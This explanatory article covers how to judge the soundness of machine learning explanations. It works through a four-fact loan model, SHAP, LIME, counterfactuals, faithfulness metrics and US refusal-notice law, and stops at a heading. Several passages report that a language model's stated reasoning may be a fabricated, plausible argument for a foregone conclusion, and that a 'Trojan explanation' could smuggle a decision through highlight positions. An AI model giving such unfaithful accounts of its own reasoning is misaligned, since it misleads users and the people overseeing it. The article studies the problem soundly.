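# Assessing whether explanations of machine learning systems are sound: inside knowledge, outside tests and trusted validators

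## What an explanation of a machine learning system is, and who has to check it

An explanation of a machine learning system is a statement, in numbers or words, of why the system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Lenders give explanations to applicants they reject, engineers use them to find faults, and bank supervisors expect them from banks that rely on models for important decisions. The research field that produces them is called explainable AI, or XAI. The name is fairly new, but the medical system MYCIN already had an explanation component in the 1970s, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. An explanation can be clear and persuasive but still misdescribe the model. Someone therefore has to judge its soundness, meaning whether it is true of the model, and the person who receives it is often badly placed to do so.

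### Models and their weights

A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a list of facts about a loan applicant, and returns an output, such as a decision or a risk score. Practitioners call each of these facts a feature. The model calculates its output using weights, which are numbers that set how much each quantity in the calculation counts towards the next one. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many passes through past cases until the outputs match the known results well enough.

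In a small model, the weights can serve as reasons. If a lender adds two points for a late payment and one for high debt, and refuses anyone with three points, then anyone who sees the weights can see why an applicant was refused. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that a simple model is its own best explanation. In a large neural network, a weight deep inside the model multiplies an intermediate quantity that has no name, the network adds the product to thousands of others, and the same weight is used for every other input. No single weight links "high debt" to "deny". The developers can't read the reasons from the weights either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wrote in March 2025 that the strategies its models learn lie in billions of computations per word and "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

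Researchers have made progress since then, mostly in understanding the individual parts of models. Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So labelling every neuron would still not explain how the neurons combined to produce a particular answer.

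Another approach is to translate a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained another language model to do this. The text is useful, but it is one more explanation that somebody has to check, and the paper used independent methods to corroborate its own case studies. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

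### A loan model with four facts

Real credit models use dozens or hundreds of features. Four are enough to show most of the difficulties.

Suppose that a lender's model takes four yes/no facts about each applicant: high debt (D), a late payment (L), an address in a listed postcode (P) and a short time at that address (S). The model denies credit if D and L are both true, or if P and S are both true:

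deny = (D and L) or (P and S)

Four yes/no facts make 16 possible applicants. Four of these have both D and L, four have both P and S, and one is in both groups because it has all four facts. The model therefore denies 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 applicants, two of which matter here, and approves the other 9.

| Applicant | D | L | P | S | D and L? | P and S? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | deny |
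| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | deny |

The lender sends A a notice that gives "high debt" as the only reason for the denial. A has no late payment, so the rule's first condition fails, and the denial comes entirely from the postcode and the short time at the address. A has high debt and the model uses debt, but A would still be denied with low debt and everything else unchanged.

A cannot see the rule. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the scale and nature of machine learning itself. Only secrecy keeps the rule from A, since anyone could understand it in a minute if the lender published it. With a large model, all three may apply, and then publication alone would not help A much.

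### The common kinds of explanation

An explanation can be global, describing the model's overall behaviour, or local, describing a single output. Most explanations of complex models are local, and a second algorithm usually produces them after the model has given its output. Martens and colleagues note the irony of responding to an opaque system by adding another technical layer.

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the output. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, starts from a base value, which is the expected output when nothing is known about the applicant, and divides the difference between it and the actual output among the features. If "deny" counts as 1, "approve" counts as 0, and the 16 applicants are equally likely, the base value is 7/16, or about 0.44. For A, SHAP gives P and S about +0.32 each, D about +0.07 and L about −0.14. Added to the base value,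 these give 1, apart from rounding. Debt gets a small positive share even though changing A's debt alone would not change the decision. This is because SHAP averages over every order in which the four facts could be revealed, and in some of those orders debt makes a denial more likely before the other facts have determined the decision.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also produces a short list of weighted features. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

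LIME gets its list from a simpler model fitted near one input, and that model is itself a kind of explanation. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to the copies closer to the input, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula only has to be accurate near that input. Near A, the shorter rule "deny if P and S" can stand in for the lender's rule. It gives the right answer for all eight applicants without a late payment, but the wrong one for three of the eight who have one. Whether it is a good explanation depends on how far from A it is meant to apply.

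A counterfactual states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. The paper recommends counterfactuals because they tie the decision to facts about the applicant, and a lender can supply them without disclosing the model's internal logic. It also points out that several counterfactuals may be true at once. For example, the model would have approved A at an unlisted postcode, or after a longer time at the address, and either change alone would have been enough. "Approved if debt were lower" has the same form but is false. No single change would be enough for B, because one fact from each pair would have to change, which can happen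 in four ways.

Another kind of explanation is the account a language model gives in words, either when a user asks for its reasons or when it writes out steps before answering. This kind is the easiest to read, but the model generates it like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer. In its 2025 article, Anthropic asked whether the written reasoning represents the actual steps or whether the model is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". If A's lender had a language model draft its notices, "high debt" might appear on A's notice only because refusal letters often mention debt.

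### Provider, recipient and assessor

The provider runs the model and issues the explanation, the recipient receives it, and the assessor judges whether it is sound. In the example, the lender is the provider and A is the recipient. The assessor might be A or someone acting for A. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes an external examiner who investigates decisions or explanations on behalf of the person they concern.

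Banks have their own assessors. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reviews guidelines on model risk from financial authorities in five countries. These call for validators who are independent of the model's developers, and for senior managers who understand the model well enough to oversee its use. Supervisors assess models from outside the bank. The paper also covers guidance for insurers, under which auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. One model may therefore have several explanations, and the customer's is likely to be the least detailed. Banks also buy models from other firms, and even the provider may not know how such a model works internally.

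The authorities differ somewhat in what they ask for. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote US agencies, which define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD's principles call for easy-to-understand information that enables the people affected to understand how the system arrived at an outcome. An assessor can check the first kind of explanation against the model alone. The second kind also depends on the reader, and A may find a sentence easy to understand because it leaves out the postcode.

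### When the provider gains from a misleading account

Much of the research on explanation methods assumes that everyone involved wants the truth. Bordt and colleagues call settings where this is true cooperative, such as debugging, scientific research and a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, had a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The developers had every reason to want to know this, because the pattern was an accident of the data that would not carry over to other messages.

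When a bank refuses a loan, by contrast, the applicant may want to contest the decision, and the bank knows it. Bordt and colleagues call this setting adversarial, and argue that the bank has no incentive to give true insight into the system and a good incentive to make the decision incontestable. Jessica Hullman's December 2023 write-up of a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors, gives another motive for hiding the actual reason, which is that stating it would show applicants the smallest change that would get them approved. Some motives for withholding information are respectable. Wachter and colleagues mention trade secrets, other people's privacy and the risk that applicants will game the system.

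A provider can also mislead without lying. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that correctly tells an applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan would have led to approval, but doesn't mention that being a man would have too. The explanation can also depend on the method the provider chooses. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction for one person, based on 12 features. SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to the ninth. All four methods are published, so a provider who can choose among them has some control over which reason the applicant is given.

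A bank that misunderstands its own model can lose money on it, so it wants sound explanations for its own risk managers. The same bank can be cooperative with its validators and adversarial with A, and can send A a reason that its validators would not accept. Bordt and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated dealings can keep a provider honest if someone can test the explanations, because a provider caught giving a false one loses trust. An applicant who receives a single notice can't put that pressure on the lender. Even a cooperative provider may be unable to guarantee that its explanations are sound. According to Hullman, von Luxburg also said that the existing guarantees for explanation methods cover simple models, for which people hardly need explanations.

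A has only the notice, four facts and one denial. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules for approving or denying the 16 kinds of applicant. Half of them deny someone with A's facts, and exactly half of those would approve the same person with low debt, so A cannot tell from the denial alone whether less debt would have helped. A could believe the notice, pay off the debt and apply again, but this lender would deny the second application too. A lawyer, a consumer group or a regulator acting for A might do better by running invented applications through the model, reading the rule, or relying on somebody who has read it. Which of these would be enough depends on exactly what the lender is claiming about the model when it gives "high debt" as the reason.

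## What it means for an explanation to be sound

An explanation is sound if its claims about the model are true. We can check the lender's notice to A by changing one fact at a time and running the rule again. Lowering A's debt alone doesn't change the denial, but changing A's postcode to an unlisted one leads to approval. "Listed postcode" would therefore have passed this check, but the reason given, "high debt", is unsound, at least if A takes it to mean that A would have got the loan with less debt.

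The reading matters because the lender's model does use debt, and SHAP's figure of +0.07 for it is arithmetically correct. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that nobody can assess an explanation's accuracy unless it makes a definite claim, and that the common forms of explanation don't make one. A list of important features, for example, may mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Someone has to decide what "high debt" means on a notice before anyone can judge whether it is true.

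The soundness of an explanation depends only on how it relates to the model. Research papers usually call soundness faithfulness, and Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, stress that a faithful explanation, however precise, is still a description of the model. Suppose that people in the listed postcodes repay their loans as reliably as everyone else. The lender then has a bad model, but "listed postcode" is still a sound explanation of its decision about A. Whether a postcode is an acceptable ground for refusing a loan is a separate question.

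### Completeness, plausibility, stability and usefulness

Completeness is the extent to which an explanation covers what it should about the model's behaviour. Suppose applicant B has high debt, a late payment, a short time at their address and a postcode that counts against them. The lender truthfully tells B that the high debt and late payment were together enough for a denial. B pays off the debt and applies again, but the model denies the application because of the postcode and the short time at the address. The notice was incomplete because it left out this second pair of facts, which was also enough for a denial. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes a similar trade-off between methods, in which counterfactuals tend to favour soundness over completeness, while attribution scores that summarise data are less sound but apply to more cases.

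Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. "High debt" is plausible but unsound. The true explanation, that a short time at an address counts against applicants only in certain postcodes, might seem absurd to A. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with soundness, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't match the model's reasoning. This may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt the explanation.

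They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model would not need an explanation of it. This is right about A but less convincing about the lender's own validator, who can read the rule and see that A's notice is wrong. They assume that the person judging the explanation is the person who needs it, but in lending these are often different people.

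An explanation method is stable if small or irrelevant changes don't alter its results. A lender that sent "high debt" to every rejected applicant as its explanation would have a perfectly stable but unsound method. A sound method can also fail a test of stability. Applicants A and B differ in one fact and are both rejected, but moving to an unlisted postcode would get A approved and not B, so sound explanations for the two must differ. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness instead assume that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations.

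Retraining causes a harder conflict. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. If the model is trained 20 times on the same data with only the random starting point changed, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. Each ranking may be sound for the model it describes. Their proof, checked in the language Lean, shows that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every feature). Two equally good models rely on the two features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model cannot also be the same for both.

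The proposed remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more models and report a tie between features that can't be separated. This gives a more stable estimate of which features models trained on this data tend to use. But the average may not describe the one model that turned the applicant down.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Suppose a loan officer can overrule the model, and the software attaches a sensible reason such as "high debt" when the model is right and a silly one such as "application received on a Tuesday" when it is wrong. The officer would make better decisions with these reasons than without them, even though they have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg use a version of this example, with highlighted words instead of loan reasons, to show why better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness.

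### Formal definitions

The most direct definition of soundness compares the explanation with the model's outputs. *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) defines explaining as sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if explanations are available for the model's outputs on any input. The paper provides measures of both properties for feature importance, counterfactuals and rules.

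In the loan example, the rule "if the applicant has a listed postcode and a short time at the address, the model denies credit" is sound, because four of the 16 possible applicants meet both conditions and the model denies all four. The rule is far from complete, because it covers only four of the seven denials and none of the nine approvals. The rule "if the applicant has high debt, the model denies credit" is unsound, because the model approves three of the eight applicants with high debt.

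Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, instead base the explanation on the system's internal calculation. They represent the system as a graph in which each step feeds later steps, from the inputs to the output. A cut divides the steps into an earlier group that includes every input and a later group that includes the output. The explanation is the set of values that pass from the earlier group to the later one. These values fully determine the output because the later steps receive nothing else.

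The lender's rule has three steps. The first tests for high debt with a late payment, the second tests for a listed postcode with a short time at the address, and the last denies credit if either test is positive. With a cut just before the last step, A's explanation is that the first test was negative and the second was positive. Debt alone isn't a cut, because the postcode and the time at the address reach the output by another route.

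The definition requires that nothing relevant bypass the explanation. But the cut can come straight after the inputs, so a copy of A's own application form would count as a sound explanation of the denial. Jia and colleagues leave it to the system's designers to find a cut that people can understand. In their demonstration, they took a model that predicts pancreatic cancer and reduced its inputs from 5,427 features to 83. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separates patients who develop the disease from those who don't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell only from 0.834 to 0.826. Doctors could then see that the network used only these 83 features, which included known risk factors such as smoking and pancreatitis, but not how it combined them.

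The values at a cut also need names, and the names can be wrong. Jia and colleagues mention a system in which one model reads a patient's records and outputs "abdominal pain", and a second model calculates the cancer risk from that output. The first model's output may be wrong, a problem they deliberately leave out of their definition.

An explanation can be accepted as faithful without showing how a model made its decision. Some text classifiers combine a selector that highlights some of the words with a predictor that sees only those words. The field had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could make the decision itself and pass it on as a code, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020)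 calls this a Trojan explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. For one model, it scored 69% on film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 41% on news topics, where chance was 25%. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, but nothing in the design prevented it.

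The US standards agency NIST has a looser definition. Under the principle of explanation accuracy in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), an explanation should give the true reason for an output "and/or" accurately describe the system's process. The report treats this as separate from whether the decision was correct and whether the recipient understands the explanation, and it allows a simple explanation to leave out detail that only experts would want. NIST counts a system's design and documentation as part of its process, so a lender could satisfy the literal wording with an accurate account of how it built the model, without giving A the reason for the denial.

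### An impossibility result for feature attribution

Jia and colleagues prefer cuts partly because they proved that no method of feature attribution can have four desirable properties at once. In their setting, an attribution compares the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or an average applicant, and divides the difference in output among the features. The four properties are:

- Specificity: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
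- Additivity: if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. (This is a narrower, purely arithmetical use of the word.)
- Baseline invariance: replacing the baseline with another that has the same output doesn't change the order in which the features rank.

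The proof starts from an older theorem about sharing costs, which implies that any method with the first three properties is a weighted average of "path methods". These methods move gradually from the baseline to the input and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. One example in which every path method violates the fourth property is then enough to complete the proof.

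In credit terms, the example is a model that calculates a score as income minus debt, with both measured on a scale where 0 is average. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0 scores 1. One baseline has an income and a debt of −1, the other has an income and a debt of 1, and both score 0. Compared with the first baseline, the applicant's income is 2 higher and debt is 1 higher, so the attribution is +2 for income and −1 for debt. Compared with the second, income is the same and debt is 1 lower, so the attribution is 0 for income and +1 for debt, which reverses the ranking. Averaging over paths doesn't help, because every path from a given baseline gives the same figures for a formula this simple.

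Jia and colleagues take this as a reason to stop interpreting opaque models by scoring their inputs. The example also supports a milder conclusion, that a ranking of inputs is incomplete unless it states its baseline. Both attributions are right: the applicant does well because of a higher income when compared with someone who has a low income and little debt, and because of lower debt when compared with someone who has a high income and a lot of debt. In US lending, Shanklin and colleagues report, official guidance offers two acceptable baselines for choosing the reasons on a notice: the average applicant at or just above the pass mark, or the average of all applicants.

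Such conflicts also arise with counterfactual explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out nine properties one might want in a method for generating counterfactuals and proves that no method can have certain combinations of them.

### Whether soundness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is unattainable. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will depart from what the model does. Researchers can therefore always find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful, which doesn't help anyone choose between methods. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

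The second option suits the short rule "deny if P and S, otherwise approve", which is reliable for applicants without a late payment, such as A, but not for the rest. An overall score of 13 out of 16 would be of little use to the three applicants for whom the rule is wrong.

In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that explanations for high-risk uses should come with guarantees of soundness, and that the best-known methods don't provide them.

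Much of this disagreement goes away if we distinguish leaving out information from being wrong. A formula that approximates the whole model will usually be wrong for some inputs, and a percentage is a sensible way to report that. But the statement "A would have been approved at an unlisted postcode" is exactly true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. An incomplete explanation can still be sound if its claim is narrow enough to be true.

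The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless argues that no attribution method much simpler than the model can be perfectly sound, but it uses a stricter definition of soundness. An explanation must identify the true causes of the prediction, which for a neural network lie in the weights and the calculation. The book's discussion of gradients illustrates the difference. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes very slightly. This is a fact about the model, but it is not a full list of what caused the prediction.

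### Behavioural claims and mechanism claims

The textbook's point about gradients depends on a distinction between two kinds of claim. Behavioural claims describe how the model's outputs change when its inputs change, while mechanism claims describe the computation inside the model that produced an output.

The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. Suppose a second lender denies credit when all four of these statements are true of an applicant: D or P, D or S, L or P, L or S. This rule gives the same answer as the first lender's rule for all 16 applicants, so no number of trial applications would reveal which lender had which program. "A would have been approved at an unlisted postcode" is true of both models, but "The model tests the postcode and the time at the address as a pair" is true only of the first.

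Some tests of faithfulness do not account for this possibility. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and they leave its merits for later discussion. The two lenders are a counterexample. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a more familiar example: different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps.

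Olah also built an example in which a tool for explaining networks gets the mechanism wrong. The tool, a transcoder, is a simpler substitute for one layer of a network, trained to reproduce the layer's outputs with as few active parts as possible. Researchers study the substitute to understand the layer. Olah's layer calculated absolute values, turning −3 into 3. When one particular list of numbers made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a part that recognised that list and supplied the answer. The layer had no such part, so anyone studying the transcoder would have wrongly concluded that the model had memorised the list. An extra training penalty largely fixed the problem in this example, and Olah describes the work as preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* later found a related fault in transcoders trained on a small logical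 model whose true workings were known. The transcoders replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that matched its behaviour.

Most of the common kinds of explanation make behavioural claims, even when their wording suggests something about the model's inner workings:

| Kind of explanation | Example for A | Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | "Debt contributed +0.07" | behavioural | The average over the altered applicants gives another figure |
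| Simpler model fitted near one input (LIME) | "For applicants like A, the model denies if P and S, and otherwise approves" | behavioural | The model gives a different answer for a similar applicant |
| Counterfactual | "Approved at an unlisted postcode" | behavioural | The model still denies A after that change |
| General rule | "Anyone with P and S gets a denial" | behavioural | The model approves one such applicant |
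| Cut through the calculation | "The last step received a yes from the test of P and S" | mechanism | The program has no such step, or other information bypasses it |
| Account of internal parts | "This neuron detects risky postcodes and caused the denial" | mechanism | The neuron responds to something else, or switching it off changes nothing |
| A language model's account of its reasoning | "I looked at the debt first" | mechanism | No such step took place |

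A claim about mechanism usually has consequences for behaviour, so a test of behaviour can refute it. If the lender said that its model looked at nothing except debt, A's case would refute the claim, because changing only the postcode changes the output. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, as the second lender's program shows. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, separates mechanistic from behavioural differently. It reserves "mechanistic" faithfulness for explanations backed by interventions on intermediate computations, and calls faithfulness "behavioral" if observers can assess it from the model's written reasoning alone.

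Refusal notices are hard to place in the table. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official US guidance, which says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender's program does consider debt, so the lender might defend "high debt" as a true statement about the mechanism, while A reads it as a statement about what would have changed the outcome. But for credit scoring systems, the same guidance forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial, so that defence fails because A's notice leaves out both principal reasons.

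## Why tests of soundness disagree

Suppose the lender's notices have room for two reasons, and B, who has all four adverse facts, is due a notice. One employee drafts "high debt and a late payment". Another drafts "high debt and a listed postcode". Both drafts list facts that the model used and that counted against B, so neither is plainly wrong, as A's notice was. But two of the best-known standard tests for such lists rank the drafts in opposite orders.

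The tests disagree because, as with A's notice, someone first has to decide what the listed reasons mean. "High debt and a late payment" is true if it means that these two facts were enough for a denial, but false if it means that the lender would have approved B without them. "High debt and a listed postcode" is false on the first reading and true on the second, because those two facts alone would not have led to a denial, but B would have got the loan without them.

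### Three tests

Let x be the application, s(x) the model's score for the output that needs explaining, and R the set of features that the explanation names. For the lender's model, s is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests in 2020, which Shanklin and colleagues write as follows:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

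A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning that the named features support the output by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the output depended on them. DeYoung and colleagues worked with text, where removing a feature means deleting words. Here, removing one of the four yes/no facts means setting it to false.

| Notice for B | Model's output with only these facts | Sufficiency (low is good) | Model's output without these facts | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
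|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, L | deny | 1 − 1 = 0 | deny | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| D, P | approve | 1 − 0 = 1 | approve | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The notice with D and L gets the best possible result for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness, and the notice with D and P does the reverse. Requiring a notice to pass both tests doesn't narrow the choice to one, because any three of the four facts pass both, including D, L and P. The fact left out always matters as much as the ones included.

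The third test, infidelity, is for explanations that consist of numbers. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how much the score will fall when someone changes the input by an amount I:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature. If the changes only remove yes/no facts, φ·I is the total attribution of the removed facts. Lower infidelity is better for an explanation.

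The infidelity formula can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which changes the tester tries. For example, one attribution for B might give each fact a share of ¼ and another might give each fact zero. If the tester removes one fact at a time, the denial never changes, so the zeros predict perfectly and the equal shares have an infidelity of 1/16. If the tester removes two facts at a time, four of the six possible pairs turn the denial into an approval, so the zeros have an infidelity of 2/3 and the equal shares have ¼.

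Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three tests can conflict, using a model with four yes/no features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution that lists these four numbers has zero infidelity. But of the three attributions they compare, it is the worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which use only its top two features. The tests conflict even though the model is well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

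### What a tester has to choose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that every test of this kind contains three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

faithfulness = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ is the rule for assessing each one, and 𝒜 is the method of combining them, usually an average. They then rewrite eight published measures in this form, so that each still ranks explanations exactly as it did before.

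| Measure | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Make random changes to the input | The attributions predict the change in score | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features with baseline values | The score falls more when the replaced features have larger attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | The score falls | one comparison |
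| Area over the perturbation curve | Scramble the top-ranked features, adding more at each step | The score falls early | average |
| Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to the top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | Remove everything except the named features | The score stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | Restore the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image, step by step | The score recovers early | average |
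| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Add noise to the lower-ranked features | The score stays where it was | average |

Small differences between the rows can make tests disagree. Suppose that disturbing a feature makes the model more confident in its output. An explanation that ranks this feature highly would do better on the prediction gap on important features, which measures the size of the change in either direction. It would do worse on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls.

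### Error, dispute or an unfinished requirement

Tests of soundness may disagree partly because they are imperfect measures of the same quantity. Deleting words or blanking out features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model may then respond more to the strangeness of the input than to the loss of the feature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats the reliability of faithfulness measures as a research question and includes a framework for evaluating measures of the faithfulness of step-by-step reasoning.

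But measurement error can't explain the case of B, because the rule is known, the arithmetic is exact, and an applicant with only high debt and a late payment is not a strange input. The meaning of "removal" does affect the figures. If it means replacing a fact with a random yes or no, the notice with D and P scores ¼ on both tests instead of 1. The notice with D and L still scores 0 on both, so the tests still rank the two notices differently.

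Another reading is that faithfulness, like fairness and privacy, is a contested concept, and that people who use different tests mean different things by it. Some might call an explanation faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it, and others when removing the features it names lowers the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues reject this reading for their eight measures, arguing that all eight use the same evidence to assess accuracy, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

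That agreement arises partly because their framework admits only tests that use this evidence and excludes tests that alter or retrain the model. Measures inside the framework do disagree with definitions outside it. The two lenders whose programs give the same answers by different steps would get identical results on all eight measures, but Jia and colleagues' definition can distinguish the programs.

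Shanklin and colleagues think faithfulness is a shared requirement that nobody has fully specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but this leaves open what the explanation asserts, which alternatives it covers and how strictly it must hold. Each measure specifies these differently. For tests that rely on scores, this is the most convincing of the three accounts, and it explains B's notices without assuming a mistake or a difference in philosophy. It also means that a lender that could choose its test afterwards could produce a perfect score for either draft.

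On this view, the remedy is to work out what an explanation asserts in the setting where people use it. Shanklin and colleagues try this for the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, where law and official guidance supply some of the missing detail.

### What US law requires of a refusal notice

Since a 1976 amendment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Lawyers call a refusal an adverse action, which also covers closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to be specific and to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

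The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to be accurate but doesn't fix their number, though it states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must give the actual reason even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". The lender therefore can't omit the postcode from A's notice just because A would find it puzzling.

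The interpretation gives less guidance on how to choose among reasons. It allows various methods and describes two, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average. These methods work for a scorecard that awards points separately for each fact. But in the lender's rule, high debt has no score of its own, because its effect depends on whether there is also a late payment. The CFPB acknowledged in a 2020 blog post that the two methods date from 1982 and that it may be uncertain how they apply to AI models.

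Two years later, the CFPB took a firmer line. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB wrote that after-the-fact explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, produce approximations, and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular didn't name a test that would count as validation. In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB added that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate.

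The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other documents, in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It gave general grounds, such as reducing the burden of compliance, and did not argue that either circular had misread the law. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendments removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and a court challenge by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others will still be in written arguments in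 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

Neither step removed the duty to give reasons. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation of the notice rules were unaffected, and that the 2026 amendments left the notification requirements in place. A lender that uses machine learning must still state the principal reasons accurately, but it can no longer treat the 2022 endnote as current guidance on approximate explanations.

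### A procedure from Wells Fargo

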